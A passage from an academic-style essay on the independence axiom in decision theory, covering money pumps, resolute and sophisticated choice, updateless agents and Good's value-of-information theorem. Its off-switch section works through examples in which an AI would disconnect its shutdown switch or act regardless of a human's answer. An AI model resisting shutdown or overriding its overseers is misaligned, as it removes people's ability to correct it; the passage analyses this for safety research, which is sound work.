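The Independence Money Pump requires an agent that prefers Y to X but prefers XpZ to YpZ strongly enough to pay for it. The pump therefore establishes only the weak version of independence, which forbids such reversals. An agent that prefers Y to X but is indifferent between the two mixtures has no reason to pay to prevent a later swap of X for Y.

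This gap allows for the agent that is indifferent among all chances of a prize up to one half. Gustafsson shows that the weak version of independence for constant outcomes, which the other pump establishes, cannot replace the strong version of independence in the theorem either.

Further premises close the gap by turning indifference into a reversal. Suppose Y ≻ X but YpZ ~ XpZ. Let Y⁻ be Y less a fee small enough that Y⁻ is still better than X. Then:

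1. YpZ ≻ Y⁻pZ, by a dominance principle: making one possible result worse, and changing nothing else, makes a lottery worse.
2. XpZ ≻ Y⁻pZ, by transitivity, since XpZ is as good as YpZ.
3. The agent therefore prefers Y⁻ to X, but prefers XpZ to Y⁻pZ.

The pump exploits this kind of reversal. The dominance principle also rules out an agent that treats all low chances of a prize alike. Completeness rules out the remaining case, in which the agent prefers Y to X but cannot compare the mixtures. Together these steps yield the strong version of independence used in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem.

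A similar argument extends the result to the biconditional version. Suppose X ~ Y but XpZ ≻ YpZ. A small enough fee, charged whatever happens, leaves the first mixture better than the second. The first mixture is better still if the fee is charged only when the agent gets X. But X less the fee is worse than Y, so the agent has reversed its preference again. This argument also assumes that a fee makes any lottery worse.

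### The premises and where a critic can resist

The table lists what each argument assumes. Both money pumps establish only weak versions of their principles, and the last four rows mark where more is needed.

| Premise | Where it is needed | Can a critic deny it? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-tree separability | Hammond's argument, both pumps | Yes: an agent may stick to a plan, or care about what might have happened |
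| Reduction of compound lotteries | All the arguments | Yes: an agent may care how many stages a risk has |
| Consequentialism, in Hammond's sense | Hammond's argument | Yes: the order of choice and chance may matter |
| Backward induction at nodes the agent can reach without a mistake | Both pumps | Yes, by sticking to a plan; otherwise it is hard to deny |
| Unexploitability: it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free | Both pumps | Yes: the agent may be unable to count on itself to follow the free plan |
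| Prospect guidance | Sequential dominance argument | Yes: preferences before and after the draw may not both have authority |
| Preferential invulnerability | Both pumps, sequential dominance argument | Yes: preferences that cause trouble only in contrived cases may be acceptable |
| The decision problem is possible | All the arguments | Yes, if an outcome includes how it came about |
| A strict preference survives some small fee | Both pumps | Hardly: the fee can be a small chance of a loss |
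| Dominance | Constant-Outcomes pump, strong and biconditional versions | Hardly: defenders of the Allais choices usually accept it |
| Completeness | Strong and biconditional versions | Yes: some options may be impossible to compare |
| Transitivity | Strong and biconditional versions | Yes, but most theories that allow the Allais choices keep it |
| A fee makes any lottery worse | Biconditional version | Hardly, if the agent cares about the fee |

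Denying completeness does not block either money pump against violations of independence, because neither needs completeness or transitivity. If the other premises hold, an agent with incomplete preferences must still avoid the Allais and Ellsberg choices. Denying completeness does undermine Gustafsson's argument for the strong version, because he defends the axioms in order and his argument for transitivity relies on completeness. The 2020 article expresses doubt that sequential dominance arguments could establish completeness, though the 2022 book offers a money pump for it.

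Buchak's agents, and those in most of the theories from the 1980s, have complete and transitive preferences and respect dominance. Defenders of these theories therefore have to challenge how the exploitation arguments treat choices over time. They can deny that an agent at node 4 should ignore how it got there, or that it should treat a two-stage risk like a one-stage risk. Or they can accept both requirements and argue that an agent that pays to restrain its later self has done nothing irrational.

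## The view that an agent can violate independence and still follow its plans

The Independence Money Pump works only if the agent respects decision-tree separability and so makes its last choice without considering what it would have received if a different ticket had come up. Several philosophers and economists reject this requirement. They hold that an agent can rank lotteries in a way that violates independence, pick the best plan by that ranking, and carry it out.

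*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the argument for this view. Hammond's theorem derives independence from the assumptions that the agent carries out its plans and that it respects separability. (The post, like much of the literature, calls the second assumption "consequentialism", a word Hammond uses for a different condition.) But the first assumption alone is enough to defeat a trader who profits when agents change their minds, so an agent can avoid exploitation either by satisfying independence or by always following its plans.

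### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this position in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. At the start, a resolute agent considers all the plans open to it and picks the one whose lottery it likes best. It then follows that plan, even at points where it would choose differently if it had made no plan.

In the Independence Money Pump, the agent can pay a fee f to prevent a later offer, made on 11 of the hundred tickets, to swap its $1 million for the gamble on $5 million. The agent with R(p) = p² ranks its plans as follows:

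| Plan | Resulting lottery | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the fee | $1 million less the fee | 1 − f |
| Refuse the fee, then swap | L2 | 0.9901 |
| Refuse the fee, then keep the million | L1 | 1 |

An agent that reasons backward from its later choices rules out the third plan because it foresees that it would swap, but a resolute agent adopts that plan, keeps the million at node 4, and pays nothing. A resolute agent does not pay the opening fee in the Constant-Outcomes Money Pump either, because it values refusing every offer at 0.305 and paying at 0.302.

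### Risks the agent has already borne

This leaves open why the agent should keep the million at node 4, when it values the gamble on its own at 1.653. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, answered that an agent that violates independence never valued the parts of a lottery separately, so there is no reason to expect it to start doing so halfway through. The other tickets can no longer come up, but the agent bore the risk that they would, and that risk can still matter to it.

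Suppose the agent reaches a choice between X and Y with probability p, and would otherwise have received Z. Under separability it compares V(X) with V(Y), whereas under Machina's proposal it compares V(XpZ) with V(YpZ), where XpZ is the gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. At node 4, p is 0.11 and Z is $1 million, so the agent keeps the million, because keeping it is worth 1 and swapping is worth 0.9901. If the other 89 tickets had paid nothing, the values would have been 0.0121 and 0.02, and the agent would have swapped. These are the Allais choices, made in stages. Because V(XpZ) is also the value the agent gave the plan to choose X at the start, its later preferences always agree with its plan.

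Machina's best-known example is a mother with one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but would rather toss a fair coin than give it to either outright. This preference violates independence, and betweenness too, since she ranks a mixture above both of the lotteries in it. Suppose the coin lands heads, which means Abigail gets the treat. If the mother now ignored the past, she would again prefer a toss to giving Abigail the treat, and the same would hold after the next toss. But it seems reasonable for her to give Abigail the treat without tossing again, because Benjamin has had his chance.

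Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain why someone might want to toss the coin. They suggest that chances matter in themselves and a half chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good. Giving each child a half chance is then worth more than giving one child certainty. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail winning a toss and Abigail being favoured are different outcomes, and the mother's preference does not violate independence. That reply may be right about the mother, but it does not obviously apply to an agent that makes the Allais choices and cares only about money.

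Andreoni, Aydin, Barton and colleagues (2018) ran a laboratory experiment in which subjects most commonly chose the option that was fair in advance, then, after some of the uncertainty had resolved, switched to the one that was fair from that point on. One explanation is that the subjects were inconsistent, in which case they should have wanted to bind themselves beforehand. The other is that they consistently cared about more than consequences. The researchers tested the subjects' demand for commitment and their plans for each contingency, and found strong support for the second explanation. This is evidence that people violate separability, although not in the way Machina's mother does, since she keeps to the result of her coin flip.

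### Whether lotteries are ends or means

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) makes the strongest case for denying separability. It starts from the idea that rationality consists in taking good means to one's ends, whatever those are, and does not rely on fairness. The case then depends on whether an agent's attitudes to lotteries are among its ends or it values lotteries only for the outcomes they may lead to.

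Suppose the agent's attitudes to lotteries are ends. Then at node 4 it wants the gamble for its own sake and takes it, and at node 1 it pays to avoid reaching node 4. But at each point it gets the best lottery it can. The plan of refusing twice was never really available, because the agent would not have carried it out. This is roughly how the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld defends such agents.

Suppose that only outcomes are ends. Paying the fee is then a mistake, because whichever ticket is drawn, the agent ends up with less money than it could have had. But its preference for the gamble at node 4 is not in itself a reason to take the gamble, so nothing in its ends prevents it from keeping the million as planned, which is McClennen's defence.

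The agent escapes the charge on either view of ends, so the argument does not depend on which of them is correct.

### Gustafsson's six readings

Gustafsson argues that resolute choice is plausible only until someone explains what happens at the moment the agent sticks to its plan. He finds six accounts of this in the literature and rejects them all.

On the counter-preferential approach, which Gustafsson attributes to the philosophers David Gauthier and Lara Buchak, the agent prefers the gamble at node 4 but keeps the million. Gustafsson objects that the agent's preferences already reflect everything it cares about, so acting against them is irrational. Gauthier defends the approach by arguing that following the plan gives the agent more than it would have had without a plan. Gustafsson answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan but no longer applies at node 4, where the agent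 prefers the gamble.

On the revision approach, the agent changes its preferences when it adopts the plan, so it no longer wants to swap and its money is safe. But Gustafsson says that if an agent has to get rid of its preferences to avoid exploitation, this counts against the original preferences. He also points out that the original decision problem did not include the option of revising one's preferences. If we add that option, we can also attach a cost to it, and if the cost is high enough, the agent can be exploited again.

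The constraint approach says that an agent can no longer deviate from a plan once it has adopted it. The same point about extra options applies here, since Odysseus could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied, and these were different options. Gustafsson also finds the underlying view of ability hard to believe, because deciding to do something does not normally remove one's ability to do otherwise.

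McClennen once suggested that a resolute agent keeps its ordinary preferences but also has a second-order preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson replies that if this preference affects what the agent chooses, it is one of the overall preferences to which the axioms apply, and no second level is needed.

That leads to the fine-grained approach, which Gustafsson attributes to Machina and to McClennen's later work. On this approach, the description of a final outcome includes whether the agent kept to its plan, or what else could have happened. "A million, as planned" can then be better than the gamble even if a million is not. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about such things for their own sake, because having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it, and a lost opportunity is a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this restricts what an agent may care about, which purely formal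 decision theory does not do.

Part of this objection is weaker against violations of independence than against cyclic preferences. Gustafsson develops it with an agent like the coffee drinker, who preferred three lumps of sugar to one even while planning to stay with one, so that only the plan counts in favour of one. The agent with the Allais preferences, by contrast, preferred before the draw to keep the million if one of the 11 tickets came up.

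Finally, on the conservative approach, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. It would still deviate at node 4, because it prefers to deviate there. But the approach would block Gustafsson's money pump for completeness, on which his argument for the strong version of independence relies. Gustafsson replies that if an agent has no preference for following the plan, it is hard to see why deviating would be irrational.

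### Replies on behalf of the resolute agent

The philosopher Elliott Thornley raised the first two of Gustafsson's objections in a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*: a resolute agent either acts against its preferences or replaces them. The post's author replied that an agent can evaluate whole courses of action and nothing smaller. Such an agent has the same preference at every node, so it never acts against its preferences or has to change them. It appears to do one or the other only if we assume that its real preference at node 4 is the one it would have if the remaining options were the whole problem.

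The author's example was an agent that maximizes the long-run growth rate of its wealth, and several commenters doubted that this agent violates independence at all. The reply works better for the agent with R(p) = p². Before the draw, it values the three plans in the table at 1, 1 − f and 0.9901 (for a small fee), and it can keep ranking them that way at node 4. Gustafsson would presumably say that at node 4 two of these plans differ only in what the agent gets from there on, and that it should choose on that basis, but this assumes separability. His objections show how much the resolute agent must give up, and they would persuade someone who already finds separability plausible, but they give no independent reason to accept it.

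Thornley made three other points. The post had claimed that an agent which foresees its own changes of mind is also safe from money pumps. Thornley pointed out that such an agent can still pay for something it could have kept for free, and the author added a correction. Thornley also objected to the post's use of rank-dependent utility and prospect theory as evidence that independence is too strong, because Quiggin, Tversky and Kahneman meant to describe how people choose, though Buchak defends a theory of this kind as rational. The author answered that it was still significant that so many research programmes had relaxed the same axiom. But psychologists have reason to relax an axiom that people often violate, whether or not the violations are mistakes. Finally, Thornley argued that the Allais choices are reasonable if they reflect disappointment, but that disappointment changes the outcomes,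 so the choices would not violate independence. The author thought that this defence would make independence impossible to violate.

McClennen and Gauthier have a more general reply. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains, they think that being rational means deliberating in the way that best serves one's concerns, and that always choosing the best available action does not do this. Their test case is Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to get the money. But if you know that you will have no reason to drink it once you have been paid, you probably can't form the intention. Resolute people can, so they get the $1 million and are ill for a day. Many philosophers nonetheless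 find it absurd to drink the toxin after being paid, and count this against the view.

Michael Bratman defends a more moderate view, on which there is rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. He has since moved away from saying that this can mean acting against one's current preferences, and suggests that the pressure may be to change those preferences. That replaces the first of Gustafsson's readings with the second, so his view still faces the dilemma.

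A more practical difficulty is deciding when the plan begins. One commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* disliked resolute choice because it gives special status to the time at which the agent fixes its strategy. Suppose the agent with R(p) = p² entered the Independence Money Pump only because it lost an earlier gamble that had a 90% chance of winning $5 million. If its plan begins with the pump, it should keep the million at node 4. If its plan begins with the earlier gamble, it should swap when facing the same choice, because keeping the million is part of a lottery worth 1.81 and swapping is part of one worth 1.826. An expected utility maximizer never has this problem, because the risks it has already run don't affect what it should do next.

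### Updateless agents

Researchers working on decision theory for AI reached a similar position by another route. In 2009 the computer engineer Wei Dai published a LessWrong post about independence and indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where or who one is in the world. In the example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and your copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, button B gives vaccine B, and button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You don't know which vaccine works, and you want at least one of you to be immune, so you should press C. But you cannot find this answer by working out how good each vaccine would be if you were the original and if you were the copy, then averaging, because which vaccine you want in one room depends on what happens in the other.

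Independence looked reasonable because only one possible world is actual, so what happens in the others should not matter, but in this example both rooms are actual. In a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Wei Dai recalls that Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the forum, extended the point to other kinds of uncertainty, and that updateless decision theory followed two months later.

An updateless agent chooses a policy, a plan for what to do after each possible observation, based on how well it does across all the worlds the agent thought possible at the start, including those its observations have since ruled out. The standard example is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once you have seen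 tails, paying gains you nothing. But before the toss, the policy of paying on tails is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays.

This agent violates separability but not independence. It picks the policy with the highest expected payoff, and its preferences over policies could satisfy all four axioms. A commenter on the 2026 post made this objection to its claim that updateless agents violate independence, and Wei Dai's original theory did use expected utility, partly as a placeholder. The mugging also differs from the pump because paying on tails affects what happens on heads, through the prediction, while the agent's choice at node 4 of the pump has no effect on the other 89 tickets.

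In a 2022 answer to the LessWrong question *Why the focus on expected utility maximisers*, Scott Garrabrant, who proposed geometric rationality, wrote that every argument for utility he knew of assumes that an agent stops caring about the worlds in which its observation went differently. He singled out the step in a popular defence of independence where, after a coin lands, the agent thinks only about its new odds. In his view, agents that are stable under reflection do not take that step, and so expected utility theory is a mistake. His claim about what the arguments assume is well supported. An agent that makes a single choice, of a policy, has no later choices that could conflict with it, so neither Hammond's argument nor the money pumps apply. This implies only that the agent's ranking of policies may violate independence, not that it should.

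Garrabrant's claim applies even to a 2012 post by Benja Fallenstein, discussed in *On The Independence Axiom*, about a perfect AI that selects one plan covering every situation and never updates. Fallenstein argues that if one result of an experiment would make a plan more attractive, and the other would make it no less attractive, then the plan should be more attractive already. The 2026 post accepts this argument for an AI that stands outside time, but not for agents that act within it. A defender of resolute choice can't easily give that reply, since a resolute agent also selects a complete plan at the start. A better reply is that Fallenstein evaluates the plan separately for each result, as if the other result no longer mattered, which is the assumption Garrabrant describes.

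### A machine that executes a policy

Gustafsson's objections concern what it is rational to choose at node 4, but a machine may have nothing to choose there. Suppose a program calculates the value of every plan at the start, stores the best one, and afterwards only looks up what to do. At node 4 it keeps the million. No part of the program then ranks the gamble above the million, although we could still say that it acts against its preference for the gamble.

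The constraint approach seemed far-fetched for people, but it literally describes this program. Gustafsson is right that an agent that cannot deviate faces a different decision problem, so the program is not a counterexample to his thesis about rational preferences. But predicting what machines will do requires knowing which ones lose money, and this one does not. The trader cannot make commitment expensive either, because the program was committed before the trader arrived. Someone with the Allais preferences would have a reason to build it this way, since a resolute machine gets them L1 for free.

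The protection lasts only as long as the machine keeps to the original calculation. If it plans afresh at node 4, applying V to whatever can still happen, it swaps, and if it can foresee this at node 1, it pays the fee. To plan afresh and still reach the same answer, it would have to use Machina's comparison, which requires a record of the risks it has run and their probabilities. It would also need a fixed starting point, which is easier for machines than for people because a machine's designers can specify one. But a policy chosen at that point must cover offers that nobody had thought of, and no realistic machine can store an answer to every possible situation.

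### Evaluating lotteries stage by stage

Another approach keeps separability but drops the reduction of compound lotteries, the assumption that only final probabilities count. Segal (1990) takes this approach in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*. In a two-stage lottery, the prizes are themselves lotteries. Segal replaces independence with compound independence: if X ≻ Y, then replacing Y with X as one of the prizes makes the two-stage lottery better.

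Compound independence is much weaker than independence unless it is combined with reduction. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y. Compound independence implies that the agent prefers a two-stage lottery that leads to X with probability p and to Z otherwise over one that leads to Y with probability p and to Z otherwise. Reduction makes these equivalent to the one-stage lotteries XpZ and YpZ, so independence follows. Without reduction, compound independence implies nothing about how the agent ranks XpZ and YpZ. Segal shows that the two axioms together with continuity imply expected utility, while either one alone is compatible with any preferences over one-stage lotteries.

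An agent can satisfy compound independence by working backward. It replaces each second-stage lottery with a sure amount that it considers equally good, and then applies V to the first stage. For the agent with R(p) = p², the gamble at node 4 is as good as a sure amount with a utility of 1.653. At node 1, the agent therefore treats refusing the fee and later swapping as an 89% chance of utility 1 and an 11% chance of utility 1.653, which has a value of 1 + 0.11² × 0.653, or about 1.008. That is better than keeping the million, so the agent is content to swap both before and after the draw, and has no reason to pay the fee. When offered L1 and L2 as one-stage lotteries, it still prefers L1.

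The Constant-Outcomes Money Pump is harder to dismiss. The trader charges 0.003 before a coin toss, or 0.006 for a swap after it. Evaluating in stages, the agent values the original arrangement at about 0.257 and swapping after either result at 0.259, net of fees. It refuses to pay before the toss and swaps whichever way the coin lands, even though the swaps leave its overall chances of each prize unchanged. The agent judges that it has bought something better, but anyone who counts only final probabilities will say that it has paid 0.006 for nothing.

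This drawback comes from giving up reduction. *Revisiting independence and stochastic dominance for compound lotteries* explains that, under reduction, independence is equivalent to respecting stochastic dominance among compound lotteries. An agent that violates independence must therefore give up either reduction or this kind of dominance, and Segal's approach gives up reduction.

Whether that is reasonable depends on whether anything besides final probabilities can matter. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that it can, because someone who values chances may care about the chances they have along the way. Segal notes that people do not always obey reduction in experiments but seem to satisfy compound independence. But an agent that evaluates lotteries in stages also cares how it learns the result. The agent with R(p) = p² values L2 at 0.990 if it learns the result all at once, and at 1.008 if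 it first learns whether one of the 11 tickets has come up. It values L1 at 1 in both cases. A trader can therefore get it to choose L2 over L1 by announcing the result in two steps, without changing the prizes or the odds.

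## What an agent loses when it foresees its own changes of mind

An agent that violates independence can judge risks by the final probabilities of outcomes rather than stage by stage, and decide at each point by what can still happen rather than by an earlier plan. In sophisticated choice, such an agent also predicts its later decisions. It uses backward induction to rule out every plan it would abandon, then picks the best of the rest. A naive agent starts the plan that looks best now without checking whether it will finish it.

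A sophisticated agent always predicts its own later choices correctly. The agent with R(p) = p² does this and still pays the fee in the Independence Money Pump, so better self-knowledge would not prevent the loss.

### A bonus refused

In *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015), Briggs presents this same loss as a case of an agent turning down a gift. The agent, Rhoda, has R(p) = p² and will choose between L1, a sure $1 million, and L2, which differs from L1 on 11 of the hundred tickets. Before she chooses, someone offers her a small bonus along with information about whether the winning ticket is one of the 11. She can take both or neither. Buchak replies on Rhoda's behalf in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*.

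Suppose that Rhoda has the same utilities as the agent in the money pump and that the bonus adds 0.005 whatever happens.

| Plan | Result | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the offer and choose L1 | L1 | 1 |
| Accept, and gamble if it is one of the 11 tickets | L2 plus the bonus | 0.9951 |
| Accept, and take the million whatever she learns | L1 plus the bonus | 1.005 |

If Rhoda learned that the ticket was one of the 11, she would prefer the gamble by about 1.65 to 1. Because she foresees this, she rules out the third plan and refuses the offer. She gets her million, but the third plan would have given her the million and the bonus on every ticket.

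Briggs concludes that Rhoda is irrational, because she ends up with something worse by her own standards and in every state. Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a plan when another available plan is better in every state, but she denies that the third plan is available to a sophisticated agent. Someone without a discount coupon does nothing wrong by paying full price for a baseball ticket, although paying less would have been better wherever they sat. Rhoda cannot choose the whole third plan at any single time, because she can accept the offer now but cannot yet make the later choice.

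Briggs answers that Rhoda could perform each step of the plan when its time came, so the plan is available to her even if it is not available at any one time. Buchak replies that this undermines the reason for sophisticated choice. If we think of a person as a series of momentary selves, each able to influence later ones only as it might influence other people, then it makes sense for Rhoda to treat her later choice as fixed, but she cannot choose the third plan. If we instead think of a person as a single agent who acts over time, then the third plan is available, but Rhoda should adopt it and carry it out, as a resolute agent would, and she gets the bonus.

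To support the first picture, Buchak replaces Rhoda with two people who share her preferences. The first decides whether to accept the offer, and the second, who will know about the ticket, makes the later choice. Both would be better off if the first accepted and the second took the million, but the second would gamble, so the first refuses. On the standard view in game theory, this result is unfortunate for both, but neither has made a mistake. Buchak concedes that someone who accepts her theory cannot hold both that agents should choose in a sophisticated way and that rationality makes demands on a person over time.

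Her reply is a good defence of Rhoda at each moment, but Rhoda still loses the bonus. Anyone affected by the combined results of Rhoda's choices, including Rhoda, has a reason to want her to be resolute or to have different preferences.

Briggs also objects that Rhoda's decisions are harder to simplify. An expected utility maximizer deciding whether to buy a frozen yogurt that might be cursed and might come with a topping can value each possibility separately and then combine the values. For Rhoda, how much one part of a gamble contributes can depend on the rest. Buchak shows that Rhoda can still evaluate the cursed and uncursed outcomes separately if every cursed outcome is worse than every uncursed one, because changes within one group then do not affect the ranks in the other. Rhoda cannot do this for yogurts with and without a topping, since the outcomes in those groups overlap in the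 ranking.

### Paying not to know

Rhoda turns down free information along with the bonus. An expected utility maximizer would never need to, by a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out its assumptions. The agent will learn which one of several mutually exclusive events E has occurred. Learning costs nothing and changes neither its options nor its utilities. The agent is certain that it will update its probabilities by conditionalization, the standard rule for taking account of evidence, and then maximize expected utility. Under these assumptions,

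Σ P(E) × (highest expected utility given E) ≥ highest expected utility now.

To prove this, let f be the option that is best now. Whatever the agent learns, it can still choose f, so its best option after learning E is at least as good as f given E. Averaging the expected utilities of these best options over the events gives the left side of the formula, and averaging those of f gives f's expected utility now. The second average equals f's current expected utility because expected utility is linear in the probabilities. This step fails for Rhoda, whose value for a lottery is not the average of her values for its parts.

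In a medical example, a standard treatment gives a utility of 0.7 for certain. A new drug cures half of all patients (utility 1) and does nothing for the rest (utility 0). A free test is positive for 10% of patients, and the drug cures 90% of those. Without the test, an agent with R(p) = p² values the drug at 0.25 and takes the standard treatment. After a positive result, it would value the drug at 0.81 and switch to it. After a negative result, the drug's chance of a cure would be about 46%, so the agent would stay with the standard treatment.

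Taking the test therefore means a 9% chance of a cure, a 90% chance of the standard result and a 1% chance of failure. The agent values this at 0.7 × 0.99² + 0.3 × 0.09², which is 0.6885, and would give up as much as 0.0115 in utility to avoid seeing the result. An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities values the test at 0.72 and would give up as much as 0.02 to see the result. The difference arises because the first agent gives almost twice as much weight to the 1% of cases in which the test misleads the patient into switching. Both agents would welcome a test that was never wrong, because an agent that respects dominance has no reason to avoid information that reveals exactly which option is best.

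*Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (Wakker 1988) shows that every violation of independence produces a case in which the agent would decline free information. Suppose an agent prefers Y to X but prefers XpZ (X with probability p, otherwise Z) to YpZ. It must choose between the two mixtures, and can first find out for free whether it will get Z. If it finds out, it will choose Y whenever it isn't getting Z, which amounts to choosing YpZ. If it stays ignorant, it can choose XpZ, which it prefers. So an agent that never declines free information must satisfy independence.

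Wakker's argument assumes that information changes only the agent's probabilities, so it excludes ordinary reasons for avoiding information, such as fear of bad news or the effort of absorbing it. It also assumes that the agent cannot settle its later choice in advance. A resolute patient could take the test, ignore a positive result and lose nothing. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, notes that Wakker's setting assumes that compound lotteries reduce to simple ones. An agent that evaluates risks in stages would value the test at 0.701 and take it. Wakker allows that one could read the argument as a proposal about how to set up decision theory rather than as an independent defence of the axiom.

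### Whether an AI would leave its off switch alone

Good's theorem has an application in AI safety. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that wants to satisfy a human's preferences but is unsure what they are. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an assistant called Rob considers booking Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anything between −40 and 60, so booking without asking has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, with an average utility of 30. Otherwise nothing happens, so asking has an expected utility of 18.

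More generally, if the human approves exactly the actions that do no harm, a robot that maximizes expected utility always does at least as well by deferring. *The Off-Switch Game* calls this reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem about free information. Neth objects that the guarantee depends on the robot valuing information. Designers might want AI systems that pay special attention to worst cases or that handle unknown probabilities cautiously, but both kinds sometimes avoid information.

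In the original game, however, a robot that violates independence would still defer. The human's answers are always right, so deferring yields the value of the action when that is positive and zero when it is negative. Deferring is therefore at least as good as acting or switching off, whatever the human wants, and any agent that respects dominance will defer. Neth's objection applies when the human may be wrong or the answer settles only part of the question.

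The numbers from the medical test fit such a case. Suppose an AI runs a hospital's power supply, and keeping it running is worth 0.7. An operator will order a shutdown with probability 0.1, and such an order would be right nine times in ten. Stopping would be worth 1 if the order were right and 0 if it were wrong, which would be a disaster. An AI with R(p) = p² that uses sophisticated choice values leaving the shutdown switch connected at 0.6885, which is less than 0.7, so it would disconnect the switch if it could. If the order arrived, it would obey, because it would then value stopping at 0.81. A resolute AI would not help the operator either, because it would leave the switch connected but ignore the order. An expected utility maximizer would leave the switch connected and obey.

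But maximizing expected utility does not guarantee deference either. In Neth's second example, Rob thinks that Alice's utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 40, and asking her and following her answer has 40.5 if her answers are reliable. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is the opposite of what she wants, perhaps because Rob mishears her or she deceives herself, booking without asking is better than following her answer. Rob still has no reason to avoid hearing her answer, which is consistent with Good's theorem, but it would not defer to her, because it would book the hotel whatever she said.

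In this example, violating independence makes Rob defer more. With R(p) = p², booking without asking is worth about 23.3, while asking is worth 24.3 if Alice is reliable. Rob keeps deferring until her error rate reaches almost 2%. The extra weight on bad outcomes now counts against booking, which has a 10% chance of making Alice worse off. So an AI of this kind will be more willing than an expected utility maximizer to accept correction when it considers acting the risky option, and less willing when it considers stopping the risky option.

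Neth gives a further reason why Good's theorem may not apply to real systems. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable, and a sensible agent will allow for some chance that its own updating goes wrong. Given any such chance, there are situations in which the agent must decline information to maximize expected utility. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows, and find that even an AI assisting a rational human sometimes avoids shutdown. The original guarantee therefore depends on several assumptions, including independence.

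### What quasiconvexity prevents

An agent that violates independence can still satisfy weaker conditions that limit its losses. In *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, Green (1987) considers a trader who knows an agent's preferences, can split a lottery into stages, and can offer a replacement after each stage. The agent is naive and accepts any replacement it considers at least as good as its current lottery. Green asks when the trader can leave the agent with a lottery that is stochastically dominated by the one it started with.

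The trader can do this from some sure starting amount of money exactly when the agent's preferences are not quasiconvex, that is, when it ranks some mixture of two lotteries above both of them. For example, an agent with R(p) = √p and utility linear in money values a 25% chance of $100 at $50, but it values a coin toss between that chance and a sure $50 at $57.21. It will therefore give up $57 for the coin toss and end with either $50 from the toss or $51 from selling the 25% chance back to the trader.

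Quasiconvex preferences prevent this because, whenever a lottery splits into branches, at least one branch is as good as the whole lottery. Green follows these branches to the end and shows that the agent always keeps some chance of finishing with more than it started with.

If the agent's starting position is itself risky and the trader can observe how the risk turns out, any violation of independence allows a sure loss, even if the agent's preferences are quasiconvex. Suppose a naive Rhoda owns L2 and pays a small fee to exchange it for L1. If one of the 11 tickets then comes up, she pays again to exchange her million for the gamble. Whichever ticket comes up, she ends up with what L2 would have given her, minus at least one fee. Green concludes that the argument strongly supports quasiconvexity but gives only qualified support to independence, since someone would have to hold one of these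 risky positions to lose money. Most agents do hold risky positions, though not necessarily the ones a trader would need.

The guarantee also depends on the agent being naive, because foresight can cause losses as well as prevent them. A sophisticated agent with R(p) = √p would refuse the coin toss, because it could foresee ending with at most $51. But an agent with R(p) = p² has quasiconvex preferences and starts the Independence Money Pump with $1 million for certain. If it is sophisticated, it pays the fee. Green's naive agent would refuse, since paying leaves it with less than it already has.

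### What betweenness preserves

For sophisticated agents, the most useful positive result concerns betweenness, the axiom that a mixture of two lotteries never ranks above the better one or below the worse one. In *Ascending Bid Auctions with Behaviorally Consistent Bidders*, Karni and Safra (1988) study an auction in which the price rises in steps and anyone who drops out cannot return. They treat each bidder as a series of agents, one at each price, each correctly predicting what the later ones will do. A bidder's value for the object is the price at which it would be indifferent between buying the object and keeping its money.

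If a bidder's preferences satisfy betweenness, it is optimal for the bidder to stay in until the price reaches its value and then leave, whatever the others do. Above that price, staying in leads to a mixture of keeping its money and buying at prices it would rather not pay, and by betweenness no such mixture is better than keeping its money. Below that price, the same reasoning favours staying. If all bidders behave this way, the one who values the object most wins it. A bidder that strictly likes mixtures may stay in past its value, because a small chance of buying at a price it would refuse outright can be attractive. The object may then go to a bidder who doesn't value it most.

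In *Dynamic consistency, revelations in auctions and the structure of preferences*, Karni and Safra (1989) prove that bids in an ascending auction equal values only if preferences satisfy betweenness. They also show that only expected utility maximizers bid in a dynamically consistent way. So a bidder whose preferences satisfy betweenness but not independence will bid its value, though it may have preferred a different plan when the auction began.

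Betweenness has a further advantage for agents that do carry out their best overall plan. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) gives the example of a commuter with two equally good plans: drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. One would expect driving in the rain and walking in the sun to be just as good. Gul and Lantto prove that, if preferences are continuous and respect stochastic dominance, such recombined plans are always equally good exactly when the preferences satisfy betweenness.

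### Giving up completeness instead

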